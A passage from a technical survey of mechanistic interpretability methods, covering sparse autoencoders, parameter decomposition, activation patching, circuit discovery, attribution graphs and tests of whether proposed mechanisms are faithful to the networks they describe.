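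Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. Some features also do not correspond to a single direction. There is little reason to expect single neurons in the residual stream to be meaningful, because no operation there treats them separately.

### Sparse autoencoders

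Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on another network's activations. It turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z$$

Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature. There are typically 2 to 16 times as many features as there are numbers in $h$. Training minimizes

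$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes using many features, so most strengths end up at zero for any one input. Counting the active features directly wouldn't work with gradient descent, because the count doesn't change when a weight moves slightly. Researchers fix the length of each column at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every column, without using fewer features.

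The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. If a feature's true strength is 1, training chooses the estimated strength $z$ that minimizes $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$. The minimum is at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$, which is 0.9 when $\lambda = 0.2$. Newer versions avoid this. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features, commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature and leave any strength above it unchanged. These versions reconstruct activations more accurately, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not reliably make them more useful in later tasks.

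The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Researchers can then test the guess by removing or strengthening the feature and seeing how the network's output changes.

### How the features can go wrong

In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the features may almost never activate, and others duplicate one another. These faults mostly waste space. Absorption, in which a feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead, can mislead people who rely on the feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" because a feature for "short" does.

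The training loss encourages this. Suppose that the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two features, each with a strength of 1, add $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt2$, which adds only $1.41\lambda$. The general "starts with S" feature then stays off, although the word starts with S. If the general feature stood for something dangerous, a monitor that relied on it would miss some cases.

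Features also split as the autoencoder grows. A feature that activates on "bank" in any sense may become one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement. It may instead become several narrow features that merely detect particular words.

Retraining with a different random seed often leaves fewer than half of the features unchanged. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating the features as one valid approximate description of the activations, not as the network's true parts.

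### From states to steps

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, but not how an MLP layer turns one state into the next. A transcoder addresses this by predicting the layer's output from its input, again through a long list of mostly inactive features:

$$h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The formula resembles the one for the MLP itself, but a transcoder has many more hidden units, and only a few of them are active at a time. A researcher can therefore see which features of the input activated a unit and what the unit added to the residual stream. But the transcoder has its own weights, so it may produce nearly the same output as the MLP through a different computation. Its features also split in the same way as those of an autoencoder.

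### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of the method, on the grounds that the weights together implement everything the network does, so the network's mechanisms must be somewhere in them.

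The first version was impractical. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to decide in advance how many components each input should use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with small pieces. They write each table of weights as a sum:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A piece measures the activations $h$ along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$, so its output is $u_c(v_c\cdot h)$. A table may have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

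For each input $x$, small additional networks estimate how necessary each piece is, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1. A piece with $g_c = 1$ stays intact, while a piece with $g_c = 0$ may be fully on, fully off or anywhere between. Leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{\tfrac1N\Big\|W - \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}\Big\|^2}_{\text{match the weights}} + \beta_1\underbrace{D\big(f_{\text{masked}}(x),\, f(x)\big)}_{\text{match the output}} + \beta_2\underbrace{\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p}_{\text{use few pieces}}$$

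where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $p$ are settings.

The method uses random masks to detect pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test would classify both as unnecessary. Random masks usually weaken one piece more than the other, which changes the output, so the method counts both as necessary.

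The 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) adapted it for language models and applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. Besides random masks, they used adversarial ones, which gradient ascent chooses to do as much damage as possible without masking the necessary pieces. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, and on average 205 of them were necessary at each position in a text. Many had a recognizable role. In one attention layer, for example, a piece that responds to "it" works with a piece that responds to some forms of "to be".

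The pieces do not seem to split as features do. With room for eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the room available. The masks explain the difference, because if training divided one piece into many near-copies and marked only one as necessary, the masks would often leave the others on, and their combined effect would spoil the output.

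The method also found that attention to the previous token is spread across several attention heads in the second layer. The same two pieces of the layer's weights produced this behaviour across these heads, although researchers would normally call one head in the layer the "previous token head" because it attends mostly to that token. Among the query pieces that the team ablated, only one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when removed, and it was one of these two.

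The decomposition's faithfulness depends on the test. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every piece switched on and 2.94 with only the necessary pieces, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Adversarial masks, which are chosen to damage the output, are a harder test. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such a mask and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output had broken down. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to these masks would not be desirable, but the result still means that some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces strongly affect the output.

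In one comparison, parameter decomposition gave better output than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training loss. That advantage disappeared when the methods were trained and tested on matching objectives, although parameter decomposition held up better on objectives it had not been trained for.

### Switching parts off and swapping activations

Once researchers have chosen their units, which may be heads, features or pieces of weights, they need to find out which ones a behaviour depends on. The simplest method is ablation. Zero ablation sets a unit's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Their results can differ greatly. If a unit outputs 5 for every text, later layers may rely on that constant. Zero ablation would then do a lot of damage, while mean ablation would change nothing, correctly showing that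 the unit carries no information about the input. Kadem and Zheng add that mean ablation is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal use.

In an early study, Michel and colleagues ablated each of the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest attention weights were not necessarily the most important, so a picture of what a head attends to is weak evidence that the head matters.

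Ablation shows that a part of the network matters, but not what information it carries. To find that out, researchers use activation patching, which needs two similar inputs. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The experimenter saves an activation from the second run, copies it into the first and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the answer moves towards "Rome", the activation carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts call for a city, so the patch does not disturb the part of the computation that recognises this.

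The effect of patching a part $S$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $\tilde h_S$ is the activation from the other run and $M$ is a score, often the difference between two logits. If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 before the patch and by 1 after it, the effect is 3.

Path patching tests a single connection. It changes only what part $i$ sends to part $j$, so the experimenter can tell whether $j$ uses $i$'s output directly.

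### Searching for a whole circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit in a language model when researchers still searched for circuits by hand. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. In the circuit they described, which has 26 attention heads, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains backup heads that take over the copying when researchers ablate the main ones. The study showed that circuit analysis could work on a real language model, but it covered one kind of sentence in a small model and took a lot of manual work.

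Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) searches for a circuit by working backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time. If patching a connection changes the score by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes it. Otherwise ACDC keeps the connection and goes on to the ones that feed it. The remaining connections form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and the order in which ACDC tests the connections can also affect the result.

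ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}}\cdot\big(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is what part $i$ sends to part $j$, "clean" is the original run and "corrupt" is the run on the altered input. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough for the whole network. As with input attribution, a gradient can give a poor estimate of the effect of a large change. A later version averages the gradient over points between the two runs, as integrated gradients does.

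Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections can be removed from the network. These usually find smaller circuits, but the result depends on random choices and settings such as the learning rate. With any method, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

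### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains one small network much more completely, a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

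The network's method is to turn each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ then have the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of activations, represents $a$ by $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, and $b$ by $\cos\beta$ and $\sin\beta$. The attention and MLP layers then combine them:

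$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Adding the numbers has become adding the angles, and a full turn takes care of "modulo 113" automatically. For every possible answer $c$, which has the angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the output weights then compute

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma.$$

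This is a weighted sum of two values the network already has, because $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are fixed for each $c$. It reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, since some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network uses five, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and an answer that is off by one scores about −2, the sum of the cosines 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97.

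Nanda and colleagues checked this account at each stage. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding and found noticeable strength at only six of 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of these. The table of weights from the MLP neurons to the logits should then contain ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. An approximation built from those ten differed from the real table by less than 0.55% of its size. Along these directions, $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ and $\sin(\alpha+\beta)$ explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations.

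Most individual neurons were interpretable too. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in each neuron's activation. When the team replaced those activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

The interventions are the strongest evidence. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP activations halved the loss. Removing those ten and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from guessing evenly among 113 answers ($\ln 113 \approx 4.73$).

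The explanation also revealed progress during training that the test scores did not show. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss during training with only the five frequencies present, and again with only those frequencies removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network was coming to depend on the trigonometric method, even though the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed what was left of the memorized answers.

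This case is unusually favourable because the task has an exact mathematical solution and the experimenters could test every possible input, but the analysis still took a lot of manual effort. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who called the method above the "clock" and found that networks trained on this task can also learn an alternative, the "pizza", or run several algorithms in parallel.

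A simple mechanism can look complicated if researchers describe it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on multiplication modulo 113 reduces it to addition, but seeing this requires a different transform. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, $9 \times 27 = 3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5$. When the analysis sorts numbers by exponent, a few frequencies again stand out. In earlier studies, networks trained on multiplication had seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm.

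### Attribution graphs

No one can study every neuron of a large language model in this way. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to trace a single answer automatically, with readable features in place of whole heads and layers. The graphs rely on cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues developed for this purpose. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that stays relevant doesn't have to appear again at every layer.

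The researchers put these transcoders in place of all the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model. For a particular prompt, they keep the attention patterns that the original model produced and add corrections for whatever the transcoders got wrong. The replacement then matches the original's activations exactly. Because the attention patterns no longer change, the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

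$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell} v_{\text{in},t}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$$

Here $z_s$ is the strength of the source feature, $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is what it writes at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how the stream and the attention heads carry this forward, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the direction that the target feature reads. If the source feature has a strength of 2 and the sum is 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the target. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, features for Michael Jordan and for sport feed a feature for a discussion about basketball. The full graph can have many features and connections, so researchers prune it and group similar features before they read it.

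The exact match on one prompt is weak evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the corrections would make up for even a poor one. In a harder test without the corrections, the replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original for only about half of the prompts. Where the corrections are large, the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word. If attending to the right word was the difficult part of the task, the graph doesn't explain that part. The graph also describes only one prompt, and an intervention that would have changed the attention patterns may have a different effect in the original model than in the graph.

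Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in their 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The computation required is a further obstacle. The number of weights in a set of cross-layer transcoders grows with $L^2 + 3L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so doubling the depth of a model makes the set nearly four times as large. For Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, training the set takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

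Later work addresses some of these problems. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head attends to fewer tokens. The model performed about as well as the original, and its attribution graphs had fewer intermediate steps to follow. Wu and Barez avoid the replacement model by using a form of attribution patching to find a circuit for a single prompt in the original network, but the circuit's parts are harder to read. Parameter decomposition could offer readable parts that also belong to the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues split their model's weights into pieces and used them to trace how it chooses between "his" and "her" and how it decides when to close a bracket. Because the method also splits the weights in the attention layers, its graphs can also show how the model decides where to attend, but so far only in a model with four layers.

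## Testing whether a proposed mechanism is the one the network uses

Researchers can trace a circuit, give every part a sensible label, and still be wrong about how the network works. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes. For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, by intervening on the network.

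### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour suffers when researchers ablate the circuit. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues express both as shares of the model's normal score $M$, averaged over many inputs:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{circuit ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all else ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

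Suppose a model's logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than its logit for "John". If the difference falls to 1 without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.75. If the circuit alone produces a difference of 3.6, its sufficiency is 0.9.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) reports that many published circuits fail strict versions of these tests. Researchers often use a more lenient version that keeps every outgoing connection of a selected part, including connections the search rejected. In the paper's experiments, this inflated a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

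Redundant pathways cause a different difficulty, because a circuit can match the network's outputs while leaving out part of its mechanism. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A alone gives the right output for every input, and so does B alone. These two circuits are equally small, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right. Changing one part at a time shows that neither is complete. If $X$ is 1 and an experimenter sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1, but a circuit containing only A would output 0. Only the circuit with both parts matches the network under every such change.

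### When other parts take over

Both copies in that example are always active, but in a language model a backup component may start to work only after the main one is removed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Researchers call this self-repair.

Suppose a main head adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A backup head adds nothing while the main head works, but adds 2.5 when the main head is ablated. Ablating only the main head lowers the score by 0.5, ablating only the backup doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 3. Someone who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

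Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, while birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons changed almost nothing, so the selected neurons passed the usual test. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, which is when zero ablation misleads, and Yavuz found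 no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Causal abstraction tests a claim about what the parts compute. Take a network that adds three digits, and the hypothesis that it does so in two steps:

$$P = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = P + z$$

These two lines are a small causal model. The researcher maps its variable $P$ to a part of the network, such as a few directions in the activations of one layer, and chooses two inputs, say $2+3+4$ and $6+1+5$. In the causal model, $P$ is 5 for the first input and 7 for the second. Putting the 7 into the first calculation gives $7 + 4 = 11$. The researcher then makes the matching change in the network by copying the chosen activations from the second run into the first and letting the network finish. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching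 in which the causal model predicts the exact output, here 11.

The network's answer shows what the copied activations carry:

| What the activations carry | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ | $(6+1)+4$ | 11 |
| $y+z$ | $2+(1+5)$ | 8 |
| The finished answer | $6+1+5$ | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | $2+3+4$ | 9 |

Since 11 isn't the right answer to either problem, the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. But getting 11 doesn't prove that the activations hold the sum. They might hold the digits 6 and 1 separately, with a later layer adding all three digits.

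Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. The share of pairs for which the network and the causal model give the same output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Causal scrubbing instead swaps activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks that the behaviour stays the same. Under the two-step hypothesis, $2+3+4$ and $1+4+8$ are equivalent at the first step, because $P$ is 5 in both. Copying the activations for $P$ from the second sum into the first should therefore leave the answer at 9. If the answer changes to 13, those activations also carry information about $z$.

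These tests require a mapping from the causal model's variables to the network's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this mapping by gradient descent. It rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps the values of a few coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the causal model's. Researchers then measure how often the outputs match on new pairs of inputs.

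### How well the methods do

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same tasks and language models. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights. The tasks include the "Mary and John" sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

One track tests methods that find circuits. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

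$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a difference between two logits and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the network's full preference. Larger circuits usually do better, so the benchmark measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averages its distance from 1. The ideal score is therefore 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. The best method overall was a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points. It scored 0.08 or less on eight of eleven combinations of model and task, and 0.22 on the hardest, a set of difficult science questions.

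These scores are a poor measure of very small circuits, the ones a person could hope to read. The average weights each range of sizes by its width, so circuits with more than half of the connections determine half of the score. A method would still score about 0.02 if its circuits recovered nothing with less than 2% of the connections and everything with more.

The benchmark also includes one model trained to contain a known circuit. The score for this model is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method on this model scored 0.81, and the benchmark's overall winner scored 0.71. Patching each connection separately, which measures every individual effect exactly, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because they could only run it on fewer examples, and because effects measured one at a time may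 not predict what happens when many connections are removed together.

The other track uses interchange interventions to evaluate methods for locating variables. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one. The carry is 1 in $17+25$ and 0 in $30+47$, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The benchmark's successor is a 2025 competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report entries from three teams for circuits and one for variables. The circuit entries improved some scores by combining several methods or by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. For variables in Llama-3.1, the percentages of successful swaps, averaged over layers, were as follows:

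| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Best 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer among the choices | 77 | 66 | 58 | 81 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 70 |
| Carrying the one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 53 |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better in this test than the plain neurons they are meant to improve on. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the causal model.

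Nobody found good evidence of a carry. Results for Gemma-2, a smaller model, were at chance. Mueller and colleagues think the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form these methods cannot detect. The first possibility is quite plausible, since the network that added on a circle never carried anything. One strength of the test is that it can reject a natural hypothesis about arithmetic.

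### Several explanations that all pass

Passing would be stronger evidence for an explanation if no other explanation could pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one could, using networks small enough to try every possibility. One of the networks computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

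The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Of its possible circuits, 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also started from only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

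These counts probably overstate the problem. The search for circuits tested only sufficiency, and the example with two copies shows that this test is too weak. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in parts that do nothing. The task also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where a wrong explanation could fail.

Yavuz looked for the same problem in real language models, starting from a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz gave three smaller models similar two-step questions and copied in the activations that twelve neurons had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while copying in twelve random neurons never had this effect.

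Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened more often when the model was unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the threshold for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

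Such subsets may all be parts of one distributed computation rather than separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any group with a large enough total effect could change the answer. Part of the effect was also general disruption, since activations from an unrelated question typically cut the preference for the right answer by 85 to 92%.

Makou and colleagues give a stronger reason to separate wiring from computation. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but the connections specific to one frequency also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches at the same frequency gave different circuits. If several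 connections are each dispensable, a pruning algorithm has to drop some of them, and which ones it drops depends on tiny differences.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers that used separate parts for two rules, and the tests distinguished the two. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite outcome from varying seven defensible choices in the analysis, which produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't tell from the wiring alone whether two circuits amount to the same explanation, and have to run each circuit under the other's conditions.

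### Mappings that do the work themselves

DAS only rotates the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the mapping to be any reversible function. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then passes the interchange test on every network that solves the task.

In the three-digit sum, for example, if a layer's activations still contain the whole input in some form, a flexible enough mapping can recover $x$, $y$ and $z$ from them, add $x$ and $y$ itself, and present the result as the variable $P$. After the swap, it can convert the new value back into whatever activations make the network output 11. Because the mapping does the addition, the network need not contain any step that computes $x+y$.

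The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues were also able to learn one from a limited number of examples. They trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, which can't do the "Mary and John" task, and reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs for an algorithm that solves it. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Arad and colleagues therefore warn that some of the competition's gains in locating variables need further checks, because a nonlinear method may find features that the model doesn't have.

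### Narrowing the choice

The obvious reply is to restrict the mappings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparisons between explanations need restricted mappings and a fixed level of detail. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, but networks seem to store some concepts nonlinearly, so a linear test can miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. A practical safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and give no credit for accuracy that the copy also reaches.

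Researchers can also ablate many combinations of parts. If everything outside a circuit is irrelevant, they should be able to remove any selection of it without hurting performance. Removing a main part together with its backup also exposes self-repair, because the score falls much further than when either is removed alone. Parameter decomposition applies this idea to pieces of weights, using random and adversarial masks. Yavuz tested every subset, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of parts grows, since 40 neurons already have about a trillion subsets.

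Researchers can also check what stays the same when they change the seed, the model size or the details of the method. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual sparse autoencoder features changed between training runs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most of the searches select. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) holds that performing the same function is probably the only strict requirement for circuits in two models to count as the same, but that similar development during training adds confidence.

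Even a stable result may not confirm the proposed mechanism. In Yavuz's study of capital cities, the same neuron had the strongest effect for all ten questions and again for ten new ones, and the effect of the group of neurons carried over to rephrased questions. This consistency was not evidence that the neurons carried information about a particular capital.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be needed. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but predict the same results. Accepting more than one explanation is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict a network's behaviour. It is riskier for someone who wants to correct that behaviour, because editing one of two sufficient pathways leaves the other working.

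### Criteria for an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers judge every mechanistic claim on five criteria and report all of them, including the unfavourable results.

| Criterion | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlate the scores with the effects of ablation or patching |
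| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Count the inputs on which the parts have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat with new seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablate them, isolate them, and swap their activations |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Compare people's predictions of the model's behaviour with and without it |

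Specificity is the share of a circuit's total effect that falls on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If ablating the circuit changes that behaviour's score by 3 and the scores of two unrelated behaviours by 0.5 each, specificity is $3/4$. For necessity and sufficiency, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the circuit with the same number of randomly chosen parts. The neurons in the study of capital cities would have passed that comparison, so the swap between inputs is the more demanding part of the protocol.

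The proposal sets no minimum score, and Barez and colleagues accept that any threshold may be arbitrary until researchers have more experience with the measures. Testing all five criteria may also be too expensive for large models, and the last one requires slow and expensive studies with people. A method can do well on one kind of task, such as recalling facts, and badly on another, such as reasoning, so a good result on one behaviour does not show that the method works in general.

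## Turning a mechanism into a program or a proof

Two tests of an explanation are stricter than those described so far. If researchers fully understand how a network does a task, they should be able to write its method as an ordinary program and use that program instead of the network. They should also be able to prove how often the network is right without running it on every input.

### Finding an automaton in a recurrent network

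A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time, combining each item with its hidden state, a list of activations carried over from the previous step. Barez and colleagues compare today's search for circuits with work from the 1990s in which Giles and colleagues, and Omlin and Giles, rewrote recurrent networks as finite automata.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can tell whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. If a recurrent network has learned this task, its hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, may fall into two tight clusters. A researcher can treat each cluster as one state of an automaton and fill in the table by recording which cluster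 follows which for each input symbol.

This works only if there are few clusters. Checking whether parentheses nest properly requires counting the open ones, and a finite automaton cannot count without limit.

### Writing Python from a network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole route from a network to a program. Their method, MIPS, also allows hidden states that stand for whole numbers. It begins by searching for the smallest recurrent network that does a task perfectly on test data. The network consists of two functions:

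$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

The function $f$ updates the hidden state $h$ with the new item $x$, and $g$ computes the output $y$ from it.

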